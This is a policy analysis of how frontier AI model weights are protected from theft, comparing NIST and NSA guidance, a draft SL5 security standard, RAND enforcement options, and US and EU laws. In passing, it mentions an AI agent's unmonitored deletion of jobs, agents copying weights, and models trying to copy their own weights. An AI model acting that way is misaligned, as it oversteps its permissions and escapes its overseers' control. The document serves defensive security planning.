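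Kupor and other officials also argue that outside audits and reports to the board have consequences under securities law about as severe as those of traditional regulation. If an auditor tells a board that a control has failed but the company assures investors that it works, investors who lose money can sue and the company may face penalties. Directors who received the report cannot easily claim that they didn't know about the failure.

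This could be a strong incentive for the controls the Accord covers. It is weaker for weight security, because a company that has promised investors little about it has little to misstate. Securities law protects investors, but much of the damage from a stolen model could fall on other people, such as the victims of an attack it helped plan. A company has less reason to spend money preventing losses it won't have to pay for.

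Voluntary terms can be put in place faster than binding ones. The White House obtained the 2023 pledges nearly 18 months before the export rule, and the pledges outlasted the rule. Companies can agree to measures that Congress might take years to debate, and a developer may speak more frankly about its weaknesses to an official who can't fine it. However, the pledges may have survived partly because they demanded so little, and a new administration had no reason to revoke promises it did not have to enforce.

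Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, argues that the Accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her firm sells such audits and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited assessors, but she is right that the Accord leaves these points undefined. The December deadlines did not resolve this, and they include no date by which auditors must finish their work.

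Desai also warns that customers may read a narrow report as a general endorsement. Weight security is a likely area for this mistake. If an auditor confirms that a company monitors its models as the Accord requires, a customer or a member of Congress might conclude that the company is secure, even though the auditor may never have checked who can copy the weights.

Some critics want the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models. Among them is Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, quoted him as welcoming the June order but calling voluntary frameworks "not enough". Blocking a release would not by itself protect the weights, since the model would stay on the developer's servers and might become a more attractive target for theft. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill to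 put frontier AI under civilian oversight, wants the public to be able to see and question the rules.

The best argument against relying on promises to secure weights is that a thief can target whichever company is worst defended. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others before it spends heavily on security, and neither the 2023 pledges nor the Accord assures it that the others will act.

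## What NIST and NSA publications say about weights

The White House pledges and the Accord mostly let companies decide what counts as adequate protection. Two federal agencies have given more specific advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards but does not police companies. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, so it knows a good deal about how states steal data. Between them, the agencies have recommended isolated zones, two-person approval, signatures and provenance records for weights, but private developers are generally free to ignore this advice.

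### A catalogue with blanks

NIST's basic reference is SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls in 20 families. In the label AU-10(3), for example, "AU" is the family for audit and accountability, 10 is a control in that family, and 3 is an "enhancement" that strengthens the control.

The controls are for computer systems in general. Three of them closely match custody records, provenance and signatures.

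| Control | What it asks of an organisation | How a developer could apply it to weights |
|---|---|---|
| AU-10(3), chain of custody | Keep the credentials of whoever reviews or releases information | Record who approved the release of each copy |
| SR-4, provenance | "Document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance" of chosen systems, components and data | Record where each copy came from and where it is now |
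| CM-14, signed components | Refuse to install chosen software that lacks a signature from an approved source | Refuse to load a weight file that the developer has not signed |

Under NIST's SR-4, provenance includes a component's ownership and location as well as its origin and later changes. A developer that fully applied SR-4 to its weights would also have much of a custody record.

The word "chosen" matters because many controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. Under CM-14, a developer could list only operating system updates and go on loading unsigned model files. It could also argue that weights are data and that CM-14 covers only software. A standard for weights would have to fill in these blanks, for example by applying SR-4 to "every copy of the weights, including backups and test versions".

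NIST publishes three baselines, which are starter sets of controls for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage. The moderate baseline has fewer than 300 entries. None of the three controls in the table is in any baseline. The high baseline includes a related check on signed software, SI-7(15), but it has the same kind of blank for the organisation to fill in. An organisation can therefore fully meet a NIST baseline without keeping any custody records.

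### Who may reach the weights

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024, SP 800-218A) adapts NIST's general advice on secure software to AI. President Biden's 2023 order asked for the publication, but it remained available after President Trump revoked the order.

Task PS.1.1 settles the argument about data and software by telling developers to protect model weights along with their code. Developers should give each person and program only the access its work requires, and "permit indirect access only to model weights". An engineer could then send test questions to a model but could not open its file, much as RAND recommends at SL3. Booth and colleagues also suggest that developers consider preventing all human access to the weights, though they label this a "consideration" rather than a "recommendation".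 Even then, programs would have access, and an attacker who took over one of them could copy the file.

Task PS.1.3 is specific to weights and has no counterpart in the general software advice. Developers should store weights separately from training data, continuously monitor their confidentiality and integrity, and, in proportion to the risk, add further protections such as encryption, hashes, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and air-gapped environments. Task PO.5.3 recommends alerts when activity involving a model looks risky enough to investigate.

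This is a good list, but a developer could choose encryption and hashes, leave out the air gap and the second approver, and still fairly claim to follow PS.1.3. This flexibility is intentional. The publication says it is "not a checklist" and that organisations should weigh risk, cost and feasibility when they choose what to adopt.

A second NIST publication, AI 800-1, treats theft as one way a dangerous model could reach people who would misuse it. The latest version, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, is the second draft, from January 2025. The first draft, from July 2024, covered "managing the risks of model theft", according to BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*. Objective 3 of the second draft is to protect the model from "unauthorized access (if necessary)". The qualifier "if necessary" leaves room for open-weight models. "Unauthorized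 access" is broader than theft of a file because it also covers other information that would help someone recreate the model, such as the methods behind it.

Under Practice 3.1, a developer estimates the risk of theft. It considers who would want the model and how skilled they are, looks for possible insider threats, and may hire testers to try to break in. Practice 3.2 recommends protection against the removal of large amounts of data, tighter limits on staff access to weights, and two-party control.

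Practice 3.2 also contains the most demanding advice in any of these publications. It says that if a model's safety depends on keeping it secret, the developer should build it only when the risk of theft is "sufficiently mitigated". If that risk later rises, the developer should "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is under control.

NIST does not define "sufficiently", so each developer can choose the reading it prefers. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below SL3. If developers have to withstand an ordinary operation by a capable state, the two companies should arguably have stopped work on their most dangerous models, but if they have to withstand only criminals, they could continue with modest improvements.

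AI agents need limits on access too. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general list of security goals to AI. Two of its highest priorities for securing AI systems are to give each system its own traceable identity (PR.AA-01) and to write access rules that suit its unpredictable behaviour (PR.AA-05). An agent should have only the permissions its role requires. Separate identities and narrow permissions would have made the unmonitored deletion of jobs at Anthropic easier to trace and might have prevented it. They would also help against an agent that tried to copy weights.

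### Where to keep them

The most specific advice on storage comes from *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA published in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to isolate stored weights "aggressively", for example in a highly restricted network zone or a hardware security module. It also advises them to harden the interfaces through which programs reach the weights and to switch off hardware connections they don't need.

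A hardware security module, like the sealed devices that banks use, normally has room for encryption keys but not for hundreds of gigabytes of weights. In practice, following this advice therefore means encrypting the weights, storing them elsewhere and keeping the key in the module. Unlike the secure weight module that Gekker and colleagues propose, this does not protect the weights while the model runs.

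The NSA and its partners wrote for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems built by someone else, such as a bank that runs a licensed model in its own data centre. Booth and colleagues wrote for developers but left the deployment and operation of AI systems out of scope. A frontier developer that serves its own model therefore has detailed advice for building the model, but for serving, the stage that exposes weights most widely, it has to adapt advice meant for its customers.

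Draft AI 800-1 partly fills the gap, because it covers a model's whole life cycle and recommends that cloud companies help protect weights. But its advice on storage is general. It recommends protection against the removal of large amounts of data without suggesting a limit on outbound data or a way to calculate one.

SP 800-53 has a control for this, SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". NIST (2026) adapted it in an outline for organisations that use predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will fail. The adaptation mostly concerns attackers who extract information by querying a model or inserting data into it. It also assumes that removing data may do less harm during development and training than after deployment. That may be reasonable for a maintenance model, but a finished frontier model is just as valuable to a thief before its release as after. NIST should not repeat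 the assumption in advice for frontier developers.

Hardware enclaves are the most surprising omission. RAND urged developers in 2024 to start adopting them immediately, but neither SP 800-218A nor Objective 3 of draft AI 800-1 mentions them. NIST may prefer not to name a technology. Its Cybersecurity Framework includes a general goal of protecting data in use (PR.DS-10), which is what an enclave does. Attacks on enclaves such as TEE.fail are a reason to state the goal and leave the method open, but a developer can also read such a general goal as requiring very little.

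In May 2025, the NSA and its partners published a separate guide on AI data security. It recommends secure enclaves for processing sensitive information, but it covers the data used to train and run AI systems rather than the storage of weights. The agencies do not seem to have revised the 2024 guidance.

### Signatures, provenance and missing custody records

Digital signatures have the widest support of the measures discussed so far. The NSA and its partners recommend using signatures and checksums to confirm the origin and integrity of each part of an AI system, and storing hashes of each release in a tamper-proof place. SP 800-218A lists signatures under PS.1.3 as protection for weights and under PS.2.1 as a way for customers to check what they receive.

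PS.2.1 also recommends signing changes to a model, such as further safety training or rounding of its weights, so that customers can tell an official new version from a doctored one.

A customer should check more than a model's signature. Task PW.4.4 recommends that organisations verify a model's integrity, provenance and security before using it, and scan it for malicious content. Megas and colleagues support a similar check under ID.RA-09. They argue that the methods are the same as for other software but matter more for AI, because buyers can see little of how a supplier's tools work.

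Under task PS.3.2, developers should track the provenance of a model, its components and its "derivatives", along with the software used to build it. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult. Engineers have good methods for tracking versions of source code, but the final weights exist only after training, and it is hard to record everything that went into them. They advise developers to document which parts their security practices do not cover. This list could help an investigator, because a known gap is much less misleading than a record that only looks complete.

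None of this amounts to a custody record. PS.3.2 covers a model's origins and the models derived from it, but not events such as an engineer copying the file to a test cluster. A note to task PS.3.1 suggests adding models to the organisation's inventory, and Appendix B of draft AI 800-1 suggests logging employees' interactions with especially dangerous models. Both would form part of a custody record. A careful developer could combine them with SR-4 and AU-10(3), but neither SP 800-218A nor the draft explains how.

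Following NIST's advice on recovering from attacks also makes custody harder. The Cyber AI Profile recommends protected, regularly tested backups of critical AI assets, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Backups help protect against sabotage, but each one is another complete copy that could be stolen. A standard for weights should require the same protection for backups as for the original. It should also limit the number of backups, which is less necessary for ordinary company data.

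### Marks on outputs

NIST has written at length about watermarks in pictures, recordings, video and text, but not about watermarks that could identify stolen weights. Its AI 100-4, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), surveys ways, including watermarks, to tell whether AI produced such content.

An output watermark might occasionally help expose a stolen model. Some developers add the mark with the software that serves the model, so a thief who takes only the weights leaves it behind. Others train the model to produce marked content, and a stolen copy might keep doing so unless the thief retrained it. But customers of the legitimate service would produce content with the same mark, so finding it in a picture would not show that anyone had stolen the model. Even if investigators could rule out the legitimate service, they could not use a mark common to all copies to tell which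 one had leaked.

SP 800-53 contains a closer match, although it does not mention watermarks for weights. Control SI-20, "Tainting", calls for organisations to plant something in their data that will reveal whether anyone has taken it. For example, if a message arrives at a false email address planted in a customer database, someone has probably copied the database. A secret prompt with a set reply can reveal a copied model in much the same way. NIST could therefore cover weight watermarks in its developers' guidance by adapting this control.

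### The five measures compared

In the table, "recommended" means the publication advises the measure for weights, even if only as one option. "Mentioned" means the measure, or a closely related one, appears in some other role. For draft AI 800-1, the marks refer to Objective 3 unless the table names another part. The table omits the Cyber AI Profile because it sets goals rather than choosing measures, and AI 100-4 because it is about content.

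| Publication | Isolated zone | Hardware enclave | Custody record | Signature | Weight watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Mentioned (SC-7(21)) | Mentioned (SC-39(1), hardware separation) | Mentioned (AU-10(3), SR-4) | Mentioned (CM-14) | Mentioned (SI-20) |
| SP 800-218A | Recommended (PS.1.3) | Absent | Mentioned (PS.3.2) | Recommended (PS.1.3, PS.2.1) | Absent |
| Draft AI 800-1 | Absent | Absent | Mentioned (Appendix B) | Absent | Absent |
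| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Recommended | Mentioned (hardware security module) | Mentioned (tracking of changes) | Recommended | Absent |
| Outline for predictive AI | Mentioned (SC-32) | Absent | Mentioned (SR-4) | Mentioned (SI-7, integrity checks) | Absent |

SP 800-53 contains material relevant to all five measures but does not apply any of them to weights. The publications that do discuss weights recommend only two of the measures, isolated zones and signatures.

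Draft AI 800-1 is stronger than its row in the table shows, because it also recommends limits on staff access, two-party control and protection against large transfers, none of which has a column. Practice 3.1 also refers developers to SP 800-53 and NIST's secure software framework when they estimate how likely a theft is.

### Drafts that are running late

NIST plans to apply the general catalogue to AI through a series of control overlays. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, sets some of the values they leave open and explains how to apply them to one kind of system. For example, an overlay for frontier developers could turn SC-7(10) into a requirement to limit outbound data from every server that holds weights and to test the limit each month.

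NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, names model weights among the components the overlays will address. The project was called COSAiS until 20 October 2026, when NIST changed the name to COSIS to comply with Trump's order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Older documents keep the old name. NIST proposes five use cases:

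- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents that work together;
- security controls for AI developers.

The developers' overlay would matter most for weights, since the other four are mainly for organisations that use AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes it as a mapping from SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A and draft AI 800-1. A developer following PS.1.3 could then look up which controls to implement and how an assessor would check them. The plan is conditional, since NIST marks it "resources pending".

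The timetable for the overlays has slipped. The plans in the table come from the January 2026 outline, and the later expectations come from *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*, Washington Technology's report on a May talk by Victoria Pillitteri, a NIST manager who works on the overlays.

| Publication | Latest public version | What NIST had expected |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Second draft, January 2025 | No date announced for a final version |
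| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | A fuller draft in summer 2026 |
| Overview and predictive AI overlay (IR 8605 and 8605A) | Outline, January 2026 | Drafts by the end of June 2026, later postponed to the summer for predictive AI |
| Generative AI overlay (IR 8605B) | None | A draft in 2026 or 2027 |
| Developers' overlay (IR 8605C) | None | A draft in 2026 or 2027 |
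| Agent overlay (IR 8605D) | None | A draft in late summer or early autumn 2026 |

On 20 October the project page still listed only a concept paper from August 2025 and the outline for predictive AI. No later version of the Cyber AI Profile seems to have appeared either. NIST had planned to finish the overlays in 2027, if it had the resources.

NIST's order of work does little for weight security. In January, the developers' overlay came after those for predictive and generative AI. By May, NIST was expecting a draft on agents by early autumn, but Washington Technology's article gave no date for the developers' overlay. The article reported that Pillitteri acknowledged standards can't keep pace with AI. Some delay is understandable, because NIST consults widely and can revise each overlay using what it learned from the one before.

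Much remains to be done. In the outline, NIST worked through 11 controls in some detail and named several dozen others as candidates. SR-4 is among the candidates, but AU-10(3) and CM-14 are not. NIST warned that the list was incomplete, and the outline is for companies that screen job applicants, which need custody records less than frontier developers do.

The outline also assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. In the federal system, "moderate" means that a security failure would have a serious effect, while "high" means a severe or catastrophic one. The moderate baseline seems about right for a model that sorts CVs, but it is hard to justify for one whose theft could help a hostile state attack power grids. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), a set of slides from January, includes a discussion question on whether the moderate baseline adequately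 captures the risks of AI. An independent group has drafted its own overlay for defending against attackers at the SL5 level.

### When the advice becomes binding

NIST's publications have legal force only when others require their use. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires federal agencies to follow SP 800-53. Private companies have no such general duty, and SP 800-218A (Booth et al.) states that they may use it "on a voluntary basis". NIST's standards also do not automatically apply to national security systems, such as classified military networks, which have their own rules.

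A developer that sells to the government may have to follow some of these controls. Cloud services for federal agencies generally go through FedRAMP, an approval programme that uses controls from SP 800-53. A developer might serve agencies from an approved cloud but train its models on a separate cluster that no agency uses. FedRAMP's conditions would cover the approved service, but a thief could still take the same weights from the training cluster. To prevent this, the contract would have to cover every copy of the model.

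Defence contracts have a similar limit. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information generally have to protect it under another NIST publication, SP 800-171, which draws on the same catalogue. This requirement might cover the weights of a model that a company trains on such information for the Pentagon, but usually not those of a model it developed for its own business without government information, however dangerous their theft might be.

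This kind of obligation can also disappear, as one based on NIST's secure software framework did. In 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain statements from their software suppliers that they followed practices from the framework. In January 2026, it withdrew the general requirement and let each agency decide. The framework was still as useful, but suppliers could no longer assume that every agency would ask for a statement.

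Private contracts can make the advice binding too. Booth and colleagues suggest that a customer and a developer agree on who is responsible for each task and how each will show that it has done its part. A bank, for example, could refuse to buy a model unless the developer followed PS.1.3. HITRUST, a private certification scheme, cites the NSA's April 2024 advice on strict access controls as a source for one of its AI requirements. A customer that insists on HITRUST certification makes part of that advice compulsory for its supplier.

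Customers are more likely to demand signatures, which protect them directly, than measures that stop a foreign state from copying the weights.

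## The draft SL5 standard and the ways it could become binding

NIST has not yet published its overlay for AI developers, but an independent group has published a draft overlay for SL5, the highest level on RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes what a company would have to build to reach that level. The draft is version 0.1, and nobody has to follow it.

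Its six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank whose chief executive is one of the six, lists the task force's team on its web page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The technical side has about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier developers and data-centre companies. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but this does not imply that they endorse it. These contributors know the systems well, but some work for companies that would have to follow the rules, and others run start-ups that could sell the technology.

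### Why it starts with buildings, chips and staff

The first version of the draft covers only measures that take a long time to prepare. A company needs years to put up a shielded building, vet a workforce or get new security features into a chip. Chipmakers have to include such features before they send a design to the factory, so a developer that asks too late must wait for the next generation of chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

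Those dates come from forecasts about AI research. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI might be one to two years from building its successor. The draft is mainly for a company whose models can almost carry out AI research on their own. A state that stole such a model could use it to develop better ones.

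The timetable is tight. Gekker and colleagues cite a range of 18 months to four years for developing AI chip casings that can withstand attacks by states. If work had begun when the draft appeared in March 2026, the casings would be ready between September 2027 and March 2030, and the later date would miss the target.

### Filling in NIST's blanks

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a web edition updated on 4 June, contains 43 controls in 10 families. For each, the draft reprints NIST's text, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance, so an organisation that already uses NIST's catalogue can see what is new.

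For ten of the 43 controls, the additions mostly refer readers to SP 800-161, NIST's existing guide to supply-chain risk. Other additions change the controls a great deal, as the following three examples show.

NIST's version of **SC-7(10)**, the control on preventing exfiltration, requires an organisation to prevent data from being removed and to test its defences as often as it chooses. The draft adds a physical limit on outbound data from every zone that holds weights. Hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices.

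Thiergart and colleagues do not set a numerical limit on outbound data, but an example shows how low it might have to be. To make copying a one-terabyte model take five years, a developer would have to limit outbound data to about 51 kilobits per second, enough for two 500-word answers a second. If a thief could compress the weights tenfold, the limit would have to be ten times lower, enough for one answer every five seconds. The draft suggests saving capacity by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model carry it out. It leaves the frequency of tests blank, as NIST does.

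**SC-49, separation by hardware.** NIST requires hardware to keep chosen parts of a system apart. The draft applies this to the AI chip and the server that hosts it. The chip must control which parts of its memory the server can read, and even an administrator with full control of the server must not be able to override those limits.

The draft's requirements are stricter than what current products offer. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on an enclave in the server's CPU, and TEE.fail showed how an attacker can forge a CPU enclave's attestation. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks from its threat model. The draft requires protection against tampering and against attackers who combine individually approved operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable chips will be available in time.

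In PS-3, its control on staff screening, NIST tells organisations to screen people before giving them access and to repeat the check when the organisation sees fit. The draft SL5 standard divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels also go through interviews and reference checks. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

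A private company cannot search intelligence files, so a spy with a clean public record might pass its screening. In its June wording, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* therefore describes two options. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but might need a new law. Companies that have to do without such a partnership can use the five-level scheme instead.

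### Enclaves, signatures and custody

The draft requires a "weight enclave", an isolated zone with no outside connection, and the AI chips inside it must also work as hardware enclaves. Each zone must be in a single building and cannot connect directly to another, so a developer moving a whole model between zones must carry it on encrypted drives.

The draft SL5 standard requires a signature on every program that runs on the AI chips in a weight enclave, and on the chips' internal software. But none of its 43 controls requires developers to sign their weight files, and they do not include CM-14, NIST's control on signed components.

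Custody gets the least attention in the draft. Two people must approve sensitive operations on protected models, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest clearance. But the draft includes neither AU-10(3) nor SR-4, the NIST controls closest to a custody record, and it does not require a list of copies, even though it makes people carry models on drives. A later version may fill this gap, because the full standard is meant to build on the Pentagon's rules for cloud systems that hold secret information. Future versions will probably also add measures against models that try to copy their own weights.

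### What it would cost

The draft contains no estimate of its cost or lost productivity, but some of its rules would clearly slow people down. Staff could not write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, because every program must pass tests and be signed before it runs. Training one model across several sites might become impossible if the sites had to exchange their updates on drives.

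The rule on escorts could be even more disruptive. Every computer on the protected network must be in a "red zone", a room built to the standards US intelligence agencies use for classified work. Only people with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Read literally, the rule would require an ordinary researcher to have either the highest clearance or a constant escort. The SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* keeps the rule in the June edition.

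A developer could not serve the public from the protected network, which has no outside connections, and this is the draft's biggest commercial drawback. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research inside the company. Until that happens, a developer has to earn money from customers, and copying the same weights to ordinary servers to serve them would undo much of the protection. The draft therefore avoids the hardest problem for SL5, protecting a model in public use.

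Little outside criticism of the draft seems to have been published, but the draft acknowledges its own weaknesses. It says it is unclear whether private vetting is good enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious training data, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links from the most capable states. It also questions whether certification of a company's buildings by its own head of security means much.

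### RAND's four ways to enforce a standard

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report, studied seven US schemes that enforce security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that such a scheme needs a capable organisation to run it, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards. It then described four approaches for AI.

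| Approach | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government enforcement | Congress passes a law, and a new institute inspects developers, tests their defences and can suspend their operations | Covers every high-risk developer and can require defences against states | Highest cost to industry |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must pass an outside assessment before agencies can use their models | Less burdensome, because companies choose whether to take part | Misses companies that stay out, and strict rules may drive more away |
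| Industry certification | A consortium sets the rules, and outside auditors check its members | Draws on developers' expertise and may win their support | Weak reasons to join, so the rules may be lenient |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures, and the government offers intelligence, testing and help with vetting | Imposes no burden | Uneven protection |

Mitch and colleagues rate government enforcement highest for security and for likely compliance. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because only government enforcement is sure to cover the worst-defended developer.

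The approaches also work better together than the table suggests. RAND lists government help with vetting staff under self-regulation, but companies would still need that help if a law required SL5.

Congress could not sensibly turn the present draft into law, because it lets each company decide which of its models are covered, set its own limit on outbound data and certify its own buildings. A company could comply by declaring that none of its models needed protection. A regulator would instead have to decide which models are covered, approve the limits and send its own inspectors.

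### Three existing laws

No law requires SL5, but three already deal with the security of weights.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it demands for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon | Security measures that the Pentagon has yet to define |
| California's SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations | A published plan for securing unreleased weights, which the developer must follow |
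| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | Adequate security under the Act, and more specific measures for companies that sign the code |

### Section 1513

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) became law on 18 December 2025. It orders the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and then to require contractors to follow it. This is RAND's second approach, applied only to defence.

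The section suits the SL5 draft unusually well because it lists model weights among the things to protect and requires the Pentagon to draw on NIST's publications. It also requires the strictest tier to offer protection similar to that of national security systems, and the Pentagon could use much of the draft for that tier.

The section's scope is less clear. It covers an AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and all the components involved in developing and deploying it. If the Pentagon buys a commercial model, this could include the same weights on the developer's training cluster, which approving only a cloud service would not cover. But a developer might argue that buying access to a model's answers is not the same as acquiring the system. The section also says requirements should be "narrowly tailored". The Pentagon will have to decide how far the section reaches when it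 writes the rules.

That may take a long time. The law sets a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress report to Congress but none for the framework itself, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Binders won’t stop bullets*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, notes that the date has passed, but it is not clear whether the Pentagon delivered the report. No framework seems to have been published.

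Congress also wanted the framework to extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for checking its contractors' security. The Pentagon suspended the programme's second phase in July after complaints about the burden on small contractors (Singsit 2026, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*). Officials were still going through industry's suggestions for reform in September (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). CMMC began with a defence act passed in December 2019, and the Pentagon took almost six years to finalise it, finishing in autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would arrive in late 2031, well after the SL5 Task Force's target.

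Under Section 1513, the Pentagon must also weigh better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, expect the Pentagon to favour speed. They point to a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". They want Congress to check that the Pentagon takes the security benefits seriously.

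Some senators want to go further. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June, lists the theft of weights as a "covered incident" for contractors that supply frontier models, along with attempted theft, serious weaknesses that could allow theft, and attempts by a model to copy its own weights. Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) describes an October bill that would create reporting duties for large AI contractors but make its guidance voluntary. Like section 1513, both bills would apply only to companies that work for the Pentagon.

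### Europe's code

The EU comes closest to RAND's first approach. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. American companies must comply if they offer such models in the EU.

The Act does not define adequate protection. The code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused and has to show compliance another way.

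For weights that are not public, the code is more specific than any US text in force. Signatories should keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and use hardware enclaves with attestation where appropriate. They should also harden the interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting output rates. The register shows where the copies are, which the SL5 draft leaves out. It does not necessarily show who used them or why, so it is not a full custody record.

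The code requires companies to defend against much less capable attackers than SL5 does. Signatories choose their own security goal, which must cover at least insiders and non-state outsiders, a minimum closer to SL3 than to SL5. The words "where appropriate" also let a company argue that enclaves are not yet practical for its largest models.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to large frontier developers whether or not they sell to the government. It requires them to publish a safety framework that includes their security practices for unreleased weights, but it does not tell them how to protect weights. They may leave out details that would help an attacker. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

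The law requires a developer to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A foreign state could therefore copy a model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft.

But SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which could give a voluntary standard legal force. If a company wrote in its framework that it would meet the SL5 standard by 2029, California could penalise it under existing law for failing to do so. Because of this risk, cautious lawyers would probably advise companies not to mention SL5 in their frameworks.
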